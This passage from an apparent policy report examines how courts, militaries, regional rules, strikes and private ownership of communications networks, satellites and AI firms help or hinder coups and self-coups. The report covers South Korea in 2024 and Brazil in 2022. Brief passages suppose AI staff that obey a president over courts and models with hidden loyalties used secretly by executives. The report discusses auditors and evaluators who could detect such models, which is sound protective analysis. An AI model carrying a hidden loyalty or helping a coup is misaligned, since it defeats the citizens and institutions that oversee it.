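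Sudduth also describes Philip Roessler's study of ethnic exclusion in sub-Saharan Africa, which found that removing rivals and their ethnic group from government reduced the risk of a coup but significantly increased the risk that the group would rebel. Not every kind of coup-proofing makes rebellion more likely. Braithwaite and Sudduth found that autocrats who purged senior officers after a civil war were less likely to see the war resume, perhaps because a successful purge shows strength.

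De Bruin finds that few coup attempts escalate into civil war, but that escalation is more likely when the military is counterbalanced by a rival armed force. She contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war. Her research covers traditional military coups and not self-coups, in which a guard loyal to the president may side with the coup.

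### Courts, legislatures and near misses

Courts and legislatures have no troops, but they can tell officials which orders are illegal. In *How Democracies Prevail*, Boese and colleagues (2021) studied whether democracies since 1900 avoided serious decline and, if not, whether they avoided breakdown. Only about one in five of those that began to decline avoided breakdown. Democracies whose courts strongly constrained the executive were more likely to avoid both. Wealth was associated with avoiding decline, but not with avoiding breakdown once decline had begun.

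Causation may partly run the other way in the result for courts. Leaders who want more power usually attack the courts early, as Bukele's allies did in El Salvador, so an independent court can be a sign that the leader has not got very far. The result for wealth should worry rich countries, because prosperity may have kept most of them out of danger without doing much to help them recover from it.

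*Democracy's Near Misses* (Ginsburg and Huq, 2018) examines three democracies that came close to collapse and recovered. In Finland in the early 1930s, a far-right movement kidnapped opponents and finally took up arms. The conservative president, Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, told its men by radio to go home. In Colombia in 2010, the constitutional court stopped a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term, and he accepted the ruling. In Sri Lanka in 2015, President Mahinda Rajapaksa lost an election to one of his former ministers and left office.

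The people who mattered in these cases were often judges, election officials, soldiers or members of the leader's own political camp rather than the opposition. Three successes cannot show how often such people fail, and a court's ruling has no effect if the president ignores it and the police side with him. Still, Uribe gave way to a court that could not force him to, although he was very popular and controlled the government.

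### Regional rules and mass refusal

Many regional organizations suspend members whose governments come to power by coup. African states adopted such a rule in 2000, and the African Union has applied it since. In *Defending Democracy with International Law*, Wobig (2015) compared countries covered by such rules with others and found that the rules reduced coup attempts against democracies. Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016) also found that coups in Africa became rarer after the African rule.

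It is hard to say how much the rules contributed to this, since governments that sign them may already be less prone to coups, and the end of the Cold War removed some foreign sponsors. About ten successful coups in Africa since 2020 show that suspension does not deter everyone. According to Hamilton College's summary of an article De Bruin co-wrote, regional bodies have pressed juntas harder to hold elections, but coup leaders have become adept at using elections to stay in power. In Gabon, for example, the general who took power in 2023 won the presidency in 2025 with more than 90% of the vote.

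Regional rules have more effect when somebody enforces them, so they protect much better against military coups than against presidents who change the constitution to stay in power. During the attempted coup in Benin in December 2025, the government asked Nigeria for help, and Nigeria sent aircraft and troops to defend it. The African Union's democracy charter also forbids changing a constitution to keep a leader in power, but the organization has rarely punished presidents for doing so.

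Citizens can also refuse to cooperate, as German workers did against Kapp. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones achieved their aims, against 26% of the violent ones. Most of these campaigns aimed to remove an established ruler or end an occupation, so the figures do not measure the chance of defeating a coup. Organizers may also choose violence in the hardest cases, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is.

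The September 2015 coup in Burkina Faso is a closer match. The presidential guard, a privileged force separate from the army, detained the interim president and prime minister. Unions called a general strike, and protesters blocked roads. The guard attacked radio stations, but the speaker of the interim parliament used a clandestine station to call for resistance. Regular army units then marched on the capital, and the coup collapsed within about a week. The army acted as the counterweight to the guard. The strike may have encouraged it to act, but without the army the protesters would have faced an armed force that had already shot at them.

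### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's President Yoon declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. His military commander banned political activity and placed the media under military control. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 legislators demands it. At about 1 a.m. the National Assembly voted 190 to 0 to demand this, and the cabinet lifted martial law before dawn.

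The vote needed 151 members in the building. Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung broadcast live from his phone as he traveled to the Assembly and climbed its fence. He urged citizens to come, and thousands did. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) describes legislators breaking through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police. If the blockade had kept out 40 more legislators, the vote could not have passed.

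Many soldiers avoided using force. The special forces commander testified that Yoon phoned and ordered him to have legislators dragged out, and that he did not carry out the order. Yoon denies giving it. The Constitutional Court later credited both the citizens who resisted and how passively soldiers and police did their jobs. It is impossible to know how the soldiers would have behaved if the building had been empty and no cameras had been present.

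Private mobile networks and video platforms kept working throughout. Prosecutors said Yoon had told his interior minister to have electricity and water shut off at news organizations critical of him, but nobody did it. Such an order has to pass through a ministry, a fire service and a utility, and any of them can delay it. A single operator able to cut service remotely might have needed only one willing employee and a few minutes to carry out a similar order.

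Some of the state's protections against coups failed or helped Yoon. South Korea's military counterintelligence command is supposed to watch the army for disloyalty, but its chief in 1979, Chun Doo-hwan, used it to seize power, and its chief in 2024 was one of Yoon's accomplices. Yoon also used his presidential guards to block investigators who came to arrest him in January 2025, although most of the guards stood aside at the second attempt.

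The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included bypassing his cabinet and using the guards to resist arrest. In another case, judges found that he had sent drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. An appeals court cut his sentence for this from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The counterintelligence chief's sentence fell to 10 years.

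Yoon has appealed his life sentence for insurrection. EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that prosecutors are asking for the death penalty. Such punishment may deter officers who would otherwise follow a president. But a South Korean court also sentenced Chun to death in 1996, and the president pardoned him the following year. Neither the trial nor the memory of Chun's rule deterred Yoon.

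### Brazil, 2022 and 2023

In Brazil, commanders stopped a coup plot before the president issued a decree. President Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and his party asked the electoral court to discard votes from many voting machines. The court refused and fined the party. In December, Bolsonaro discussed emergency measures with the heads of the three armed services. The army and air force commanders later testified that they had refused to take part and that the navy commander had offered his forces.

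Neither commander reported the plan to the police at the time, and both had a reason to emphasize their refusal once an investigation had begun. Their accounts also differ on whether the army commander threatened to arrest Bolsonaro. But the army did not act on the plan, and Lula took office on January 1, 2023. A week later Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, many of them hoping that the armed forces would intervene. Police cleared the buildings the same day.

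The commanders' motives are uncertain. They may have thought the plan illegal, or expected it to fail, especially since American officials had made clear that they wanted the military to respect the election result. Either way, one commander's refusal would have made the others more cautious, since the navy, for example, could hardly have held Brazil's cities without the army.

In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years and 3 months. It also convicted former ministers, generals and the former navy chief. Messages recovered from the phone of Bolsonaro's aide, and the aide's testimony, were important evidence.

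The punishment has become a political issue. Congress passed a law that changes how judges calculate the penalty for two of the crimes and lets prisoners move to a less strict regime sooner (Martins, *Lei da Dosimetria*, 2026). The Supreme Court began an online vote on the law on December 4, 2026, which was due to run until December 15 (The Rio Times, *Brazil Court to Vote on Coup Sentence Law*, 2026). By December 6, six justices, a majority, had voted to uphold it and none had voted against (Veja, *STF forma maioria para manter Lei da Dosimetria, que pode beneficiar Bolsonaro*, 2026). Bolsonaro has separately asked the court to overturn his sentence. In November, prosecutors asked it to refuse (Ribeiro, *Bolsonaro's last setback leaves Brazil's far right without a referee*, 2026).

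### Which safeguards machines and private networks could weaken

Most of these safeguards combined a rule with people willing to act on it, and several also needed news to travel quickly:

| Safeguard | What it mainly relied on | What could weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival armed forces | Soldiers who resist to protect their own position | Machines from one supplier in every force |
| Courts | A rule, and officials who obey rulings | AI staff that put the president's orders first |
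| The Assembly's vote in Seoul | A rule, hesitant soldiers and live video | An automated blockade, or an operator that cuts service |
| The commanders' refusal in Brazil | People who could refuse | Forces that a president can direct without commanders |
| Regional anti-coup rules | A rule, and neighbors who enforce it | Little direct effect from either |
| General strikes | Workers who refuse, and news of the strike | Automated services, or one operator for every network |

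Automation is the greater threat to safeguards that depend on refusal. A presidential guard fights plotters partly because its members fear losing their jobs, a motive robots would lack. If one company could disable the machines of two equal forces, a plotter who controlled that company would face only one obstacle. The forces' effective number would then be close to 1 in practice, although it would still be calculated as 2. Buying from separate suppliers would avoid this but, like traditional coup-proofing, would make it harder for the forces to fight together.

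Private control of communications matters more when stopping a coup depends on spreading information. In Seoul it helped the legislators, because Yoon did not control the platforms that carried the live video. If the platforms' owners had supported him, they could have cut the legislators off. The legislators would still have known where to go and what they could do there, because the Assembly has a fixed building and the constitution already set out their powers, but the crowd would probably have been smaller.

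Engineers could also program a robot force to stop accepting orders under martial law once the legislature votes to end it, without waiting for the president's cabinet to act. Someone would then have to decide how the robots recognize a genuine vote, and a president who expected to lose the vote would have a strong reason to control that person.

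## Safeguards on private infrastructure: the record of ownership, law and contract

To control companies whose infrastructure they depend on, governments have taken them over, ordered them to serve everyone equally, limited how much one owner could hold, or written government rights into contracts. Most of these measures rely on the government to restrain a dangerous owner. In a self-coup, the danger comes from the government and the owner is the one in a position to restrain it, so safeguards have to work against both.

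### The East India Company

The East India Company was a British trading corporation that conquered much of India with its own soldiers. By the early 19th century its army was 250,000 strong, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, and by the mid-1850s it governed two thirds of the subcontinent. Parliament took 85 years to bring it fully under state control. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* covers the early laws and UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* the later ones:

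| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1773 | Lent it money, claimed ultimate authority over its territories and created a governor-general | Political control of its territories, for £40,000 every two years |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, with six government appointees, to direct its policies | Its trade, administration and army |
| 1813 | Cut its trading rights and asserted the Crown's sovereignty | The China tea monopoly, administration and army |
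| 1833 | Ended the tea monopoly and gave the Board full authority | Administration and army |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories and armed forces to the Crown | No power to govern; Parliament dissolved it in 1874 |

Parliament had leverage because the Company needed things that only the state could give. A financial crisis in 1772 forced the Company to ask for a loan. Its charter also expired every twenty years, so ministers could demand new concessions at each renewal without proving wrongdoing. SpaceX does not need a loan after its share sale, but regulators can attach conditions to the licenses it needs.

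The state also depended on the Company, which helps explain why Parliament moved slowly. At one time, customs duties on the Company's imports supplied a tenth of the government's revenue. Controlling the directors in London did not guarantee control of the soldiers. In 1809, most of the white officers in the Company's southern territories mutinied and tried to overthrow its governor.

State control did little for the people the East India Company ruled. The Company went on conquering territory under the Board of Control's supervision, and its army put down the revolt of 1857 with great brutality. The Crown took over only after the revolt, and Indians could not remove their new ruler.

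The East India Company never tried to seize power in Britain, and its army was months away by sea. Its history shows that a determined state can absorb an armed company over several decades. A government would need a much faster safeguard against an owner who could cut off its communications at once.

### When Washington ran the telephones

The US government took over the country's telephones and telegraphs much more quickly. In July 1918, during the First World War, the House of Representatives voted 222 to 4 to let President Woodrow Wilson take control of them (Janson and Yoo, *The Wires Go to War*, 2013). There was no emergency at the time. Wilson had assured Congress that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike, and supporters of the bill presented it as a precaution. Wilson signed the bill on July 16 and used the power six days later.

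The Post Office took charge on July 31 but had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Postmaster General Albert Burleson told the companies' managers and staff to carry on as before. He later handed daily operations to a board of industry executives. The government promised AT&T, by far the largest telephone company, its usual dividend of $8 a share and accepted the financial risk. A government that seized Starlink would probably also have to rely on the company's engineers, at least at first.

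Public control did not make the service cheaper. Burleson approved rate increases worth about $50 million, and the Treasury still paid about $13 million to cover losses. Wages and copper prices had risen sharply during the war, so private owners might have raised rates too. Burleson also thought competition was wasteful, and he approved 34 mergers between competing telephone companies, which helped AT&T regain its monopoly.

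Burleson could also remove owners who resisted him. The Commercial Cable Company, which ran undersea telegraph cables, refused to combine its operations with those of its rival, Western Union, so he put Western Union's president in charge of the cables. In March 1919, four months after the fighting ended, he barred Commercial Cable's officers, directors and owners from any part in running their company.

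State regulators won injunctions in ten states against some of the federal government's new telephone rates, but the Supreme Court overturned them by 8 votes to 1, holding that the war power covered even local charges.

Congress had written the law so that government control would end when a peace treaty was ratified. The Senate never ratified the Treaty of Versailles, so this clause alone would have left the Post Office in control well past 1919. Control ended on July 31, 1919, because rate increases and a large strike had made it unpopular and Congress voted to return the wires. The takeover was temporary mainly because voters were angry about their telephone bills and Congress was free to act. A legislature that a president had closed or intimidated could not have voted to end it.

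### Equal access and limits on ownership

A common carrier is a company that must serve any customer on reasonable and equal terms. Its owner keeps the company but has no right to choose whom it serves. Railroads and telegraph companies had this duty in the 19th century, and telephone companies acquired it too.

The duty protected customers but not competitors. Janson and Yoo explain that the Supreme Court ruled in the 1880s that railroads did not have to carry rival express companies' business, and courts later applied the same reasoning to telephones. A long-distance company could refuse to connect a local competitor's callers, which made the competitor's service much less useful.

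In the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, AT&T agreed to let independent companies use its long-distance lines and to limit its purchases of competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office* describes the result as a private monopoly under government supervision. Janson and Yoo think the deal restrained AT&T more than most historians have recognized, until Burleson reversed course. Wisconsin went further and required companies to connect to one another. Its chief regulator told Congress in 1919 that the state had about a thousand independent telephone companies and low costs, but he was defending his own policy. The state also banned competing networks in the same place, so most customers had only one local supplier.

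An equal-access duty would let a judge order a company to reconnect political opponents whom its owner had cut off, without proof of a plot. American internet providers currently have no such duty. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the rules that would have treated them as common carriers. Even under such rules, an army that buys a special service such as Starshield would have to rely on its contract.

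Limits on media ownership are meant to keep several independent broadcasters on the air, and they restrain companies while in force. Before 1996, no American company could own more than 40 radio stations. Congress abolished the national limit that year, and within a few years Clear Channel owned about 1,200.

Having many owners does not ensure that they will resist a government, however. In Peru, Montesinos bribed one indebted broadcaster after another. A strict limit on size could leave a country with many outlets too poor to refuse a government's money. Limits also depend on a government willing to enforce them, which Italy lacked when Craxi rescued Berlusconi's networks by decree.

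### Section 706 and the problem of emergency powers

American presidents still have powers like the one Wilson used. They come from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*. The law treats radio and wires differently:

| | Radio | Wires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the president must proclaim | War, a threat of war, or a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency" | War or a threat of war |
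| What the president may then do | Suspend the rules, close stations, or let a government department use or control them | The same |
| When the power ends | No fixed date | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress passes a resolution |

Satellite internet and mobile phones both use radio, so the broader power probably covers them. Fiber-optic cables fall under the narrower one. Congress wrote the radio provision mainly with broadcasters and ships in mind, but a president today could use it to affect most people's everyday communications.

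The owner of a seized network is entitled to fair compensation. If the owner rejects the president's offer, the government pays 75% of it and the owner can sue for more. The fine for a company that disobeys is normally no more than $5,000, so the government's main leverage is its power to take over the equipment.

Presidents have hardly used the law, which the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania traces to a 1912 radio act and describes as largely forgotten. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations but did not take over all broadcasting. Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls this the closest the country has come to a takeover under the 1934 act. It also argues that an emergency declaration would let President Trump commandeer every television and radio station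 and dictate its programs. That probably overstates the law, which allows the government to close or use stations for national security but does not mention dictating programs. Constitutional free speech protections would also still apply, but a station could be off the air for days before a court ruled.

The law does not define a national emergency, as JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out, and the president can proclaim one without Congress's consent. Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* warns that a president could use section 706 against companies that operate the internet as well as broadcasters.

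The same power could stop an owner from cutting off the government during a crisis, or help a president silence opponents during a self-coup. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how likely each is to try. Suppose that, over some period, an owner has a 1% chance of attempting to seize power and a president has a 2% chance. The emergency power cuts an owner's chance of success from 30% to 10% but raises a president's from 20% to 30%. The risk of a successful owner-led coup then falls by 0.2 percentage points, and the risk of a successful self-coup rises by the same amount. With these invented numbers, the power increases the overall risk of a successful coup if a president is more than twice as likely as an owner to try. Recent events in Washington and Seoul suggest that the real ratio is higher than two.

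Congress could narrow the president's power to shut down communications and still keep most of its benefit. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary from the Office of Rep. Eshoo, describes a bill that Congress did not pass. It would have let a president act only against an imminent and specific threat, by the least restrictive means, and with notice to congressional leaders within 12 hours of acting. These limits would help courts strike down an abuse afterwards, but 12 hours is a long time in a self-coup. South Korea's National Assembly voted down martial law within three hours of President Yoon's announcement, and under a 12-hour rule its leaders might not yet have received official notice of a shutdown.

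A better design might separate the power to keep a network running from the power to shut it down. A government facing a hostile owner mostly needs to order that service continue, while a president attempting a self-coup is more likely to want a shutdown. Congress could let the president order continued service immediately but require approval from a judge or legislature for any shutdown. Some attacks require a quick shutdown, for example when an enemy is guiding drones over a mobile network, and waiting for approval would then weaken the defense.

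### Second suppliers for satellites

A government with a working alternative to one company's network has less need to seize that network. In August 2026 the US Space Force chose five companies to test whether their satellites could carry traffic for its Space Data Network. They include the government arm of Amazon Leo, Starlink's most prominent American competitor, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force brings 5 companies on board Space Data Network* (2026). Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, wants common technical standards that would let different companies' satellites work together. The companies are still running tests, so they could not yet replace Starshield in a crisis.

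Common standards matter because a Starlink dish cannot connect to Amazon's satellites. An army that signed a contract with Amazon but issued only Starlink dishes could not use Amazon as a backup in the field. Lunić similarly argues that a backup counts only if it can take over a mission during a conflict.

Keeping a second supplier also costs money. In the Space Force's 2026 launch awards, SpaceX won five missions for $714 million and its competitor ULA won two for $428 million, according to Payload's *SpaceX Wins the Bulk of Space Force's 2026 Launch Contracts*. ULA's missions cost about 50% more each, although the missions were not identical. The premium is probably a reasonable price for keeping a second rocket company in business. But SpaceX still won most of the missions, and even Amazon has bought SpaceX launches for some of its Leo satellites.

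The European Union is building its own network, IRIS², for governments, armed forces and emergency services. The European Commission and a group of three satellite operators signed an agreement in August 2026 to start full-scale deployment. ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026) describes a plan for 348 satellites, with first launches by 2029 and services starting that year. Starlink already has about 32 times as many satellites, but IRIS² needs fewer because it will serve officials and soldiers rather than millions of households. It cannot help in a crisis before 2029, however, and large space projects often run late.

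One option for Europe in the meantime is OneWeb, a network of more than 600 satellites operated by the French company Eutelsat, which ordered more in September 2026 to keep the service going (Jewett, 2026, *Eutelsat Taps Airbus and Aerospacelab for OneWeb and IRIS² Satellites*). OneWeb has far less capacity than Starlink, but it could carry a government's most important messages.

IRIS² also has a political advantage over a purely national network. Its private operators work under a contract with the European Commission, and several governments are paying for it, so the president of one member state could not easily order it to cut off that country's parliament. The same arrangement slows decisions, which could become a problem if members disagreed about a war.

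### A reserve that leaves out communications

The Space Force also has a program for reserving commercial satellite services in advance, the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve. It is modeled on an arrangement that lets the military use airlines' aircraft in a crisis. The military last called on the airlines in 2021, for the evacuation of Afghanistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force’s Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase*. The satellite program uses contracts negotiated beforehand with American companies and approved American subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Draft CASR Framework Calls for Pilot To Begin*.

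The reserve does not appear to cover communications so far, though it would directly address wartime price increases and refusals if it did. *Space Force Awards Contracts for CASR Pilot Program* (Jamison, 2025) reports that the first awards totaled $1.1 million and went to four companies that track objects in space. Communications companies joined a war game soon afterwards, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Conducts First War Game For Commercial Reserve*, but the official in charge told DefenseScoop that the next contracts, planned for September 2026, would also be for tracking. YAC News, a small outlet, reported in late November that only tracking companies had contracts.

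A general who loses one company's tracking data can often get similar data elsewhere, but Ukraine's drone crews had no quick substitute for Starshield. Starting with tracking may still have been sensible for a small trial.

### Contracts that say who may cut the service

The dispute over the October 2026 restrictions showed that a contract helps little when outsiders cannot read it and the people involved disagree about who gave the order. Lunić argues that contracts should cover cases where a supplier refuses service for political reasons. A useful clause would name the officials who may restrict service, require a written order, and oblige the company to tell the customer and a legislative committee as soon as it acts. It could also require the company to restore service before disputing the terms.

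None of this would physically stop an owner who controls the software. Damages are also a weak deterrent, because a person who expects to control the state does not expect to lose a lawsuit. The clause would mainly help by making a violation obvious. If only two named officials could order a restriction and neither had signed an order, a judge could order the company to restore service the same day, and engineers would know that the instruction they had received was improper.

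Customers can get stronger protection by running part of the system themselves, as the Pentagon does with Anthropic's models. This is difficult with satellites, because the company has to steer them and manage radio interference. A government could buy its own satellites from SpaceX, as the United States is doing, and hold the only codes that control them. That would protect the government from SpaceX's owner but give whoever leads the government complete control of the satellites.

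### Who controls the AI companies

Some AI companies have tried to build restraints into their own ownership. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board and are not allowed to own its stock directly. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. According to Fortune's account of the filing, a single share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost all other matters. The seven co-founders hold that share through a jointly owned company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing those votes. Their control ends if the number of co-founders in the joint company stays below three for 90 days.

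This makes Anthropic harder for one person to dominate than SpaceX. It also protects the company from investors who might punish it for refusing a profitable order. Still, public shareholders get almost no say, and seven founders who agreed would face little resistance except from the trust. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it. Trustees can replace directors, but this takes time, and they would probably not notice an executive secretly using an internal model.

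OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not keep the company running without its staff. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors. The foundation has strong formal power, but the events of 2023 suggest that this power is effective only if employees accept its decisions.

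In the Verfassungsblog article, Alina Utrata argues for making corporations democratic, so that chief executives can no longer rule them like small monarchs. She admits this would require deciding who counts as a corporation's citizens. Giving votes only to American employees and users would do nothing for the Ukrainians or Kenyans who depend on the same service.

### Shared access, audits and several suppliers

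Other proposals for AI are meant to keep any small group from having capabilities that nobody else can use or inspect. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful models with several independent institutions. For example, if a president's staff had an AI system that could find weaknesses in election computers, election officials and courts would need one that was equally good at finding and fixing them.

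Sharing a model with more institutions conflicts with the effort to keep dangerous models from spreading, because each institution is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. A company could reduce this danger by running the model on its own computers and giving vetted institutions access without a copy, but it could then cut them off. Someone other than the president also has to choose the institutions, because a president could leave out those that most need access.

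Independent auditors could check whether a model has hidden loyalties and whether executives are using it secretly. They would need the records of who has used the model, and the company should not be able to choose or dismiss them. They should also report to more than one body, because an auditor who reports only to the White House may catch a disloyal owner but has no one to warn about a disloyal president.

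Buying critical systems from several suppliers, a form of counterbalancing, does more to restrain a supplier's owner than to restrain a president, because a president needs only one willing company. A legislature could partly address this by requiring systems from two suppliers to approve certain actions, such as a mass deletion of voter records, so that a president would need both companies to cooperate. However, either system could also block a legitimate order by mistake.

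### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed new laws for the leading AI companies. The laws would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

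Amodei's main concern is losing control of AI, but several of these measures would also make a coup harder. Evaluators inside a company would be in a good position to notice that an executive had exempted himself from monitoring. The waiting period would give them time to look for a hidden loyalty before a model could pass it on to its successor. The wait would also slow a company that was extending its lead over its rivals, though only if every serious competitor had to wait too.

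Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself, often to keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable, because compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in revenue, but a fifth of the revenue of a company with $100 million. If the rules drove small companies out, the government would have fewer suppliers and each remaining owner would have more power.

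The charge is weaker against rules that apply only to the most capable models, because few small companies can afford to train those. The charge also does not show that the rules are bad, since a company can benefit from a law that the public needs. Congress could reduce the danger by setting a high threshold and publicly funding the evaluators.

The power to block training is more troubling, for the same reason as section 706. A president could use it to punish a company that had refused an order, as the Pentagon tried to do to Anthropic by other means, while letting a more obedient competitor continue. An independent agency with published criteria and quick court review would make this harder, but only as long as the president could not dismiss the agency's leaders.

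### Against the owner, the ruler and both

Each safeguard can face an owner acting alone, a head of government acting alone, or the two acting together. The ratings below are judgments based on the history above, and for the newer measures they are largely guesses:

| Safeguard | Owner alone | Head of government alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency control of networks | Strong, if engineers cooperate | Harmful | Harmful |
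| Equal-access duties | Moderate | Weak in a declared emergency | Weak |
| Ownership limits and second suppliers | Strong, if users can switch in time | Moderate | Weak to moderate |
| A network run for several governments, such as IRIS² | Strong, once it works | Moderate to strong | Moderate |
| Contracts naming who may restrict service | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Auditors who also report to the legislature | Moderate | Moderate | Weak to moderate |
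| Company trusts and foundations | Moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak |

Most of these safeguards rely on either the owner or the ruler to restrain the other, so they are weakest when the two cooperate. A government enforces ownership limits and equal-access duties against an owner, and an owner can refuse a president's unlawful order and challenge it in court. Once they agree, the government stops enforcing the law, the owner stops refusing orders, and neither will sue to enforce a contract between them.

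Such alliances are also more likely than chance would suggest, because owners finance politicians they like and politicians reward owners who help them, as Craxi and Berlusconi did. If an owner and a president each had a one in ten chance of wanting to abuse a network, and their intentions were unrelated, both would want to in one case in a hundred. If the owner always took the president's side, both would want to in one case in ten.

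The safeguards that keep some strength in the last column depend on people whom neither the owner nor the ruler can dismiss. IRIS² does best because other governments would have to agree before one country's leader could misuse it. Within a single country, that role falls to judges, legislators and a company's own engineers. They can stop an order only if they learn of it in time, and an owner and a president working together can keep it secret.
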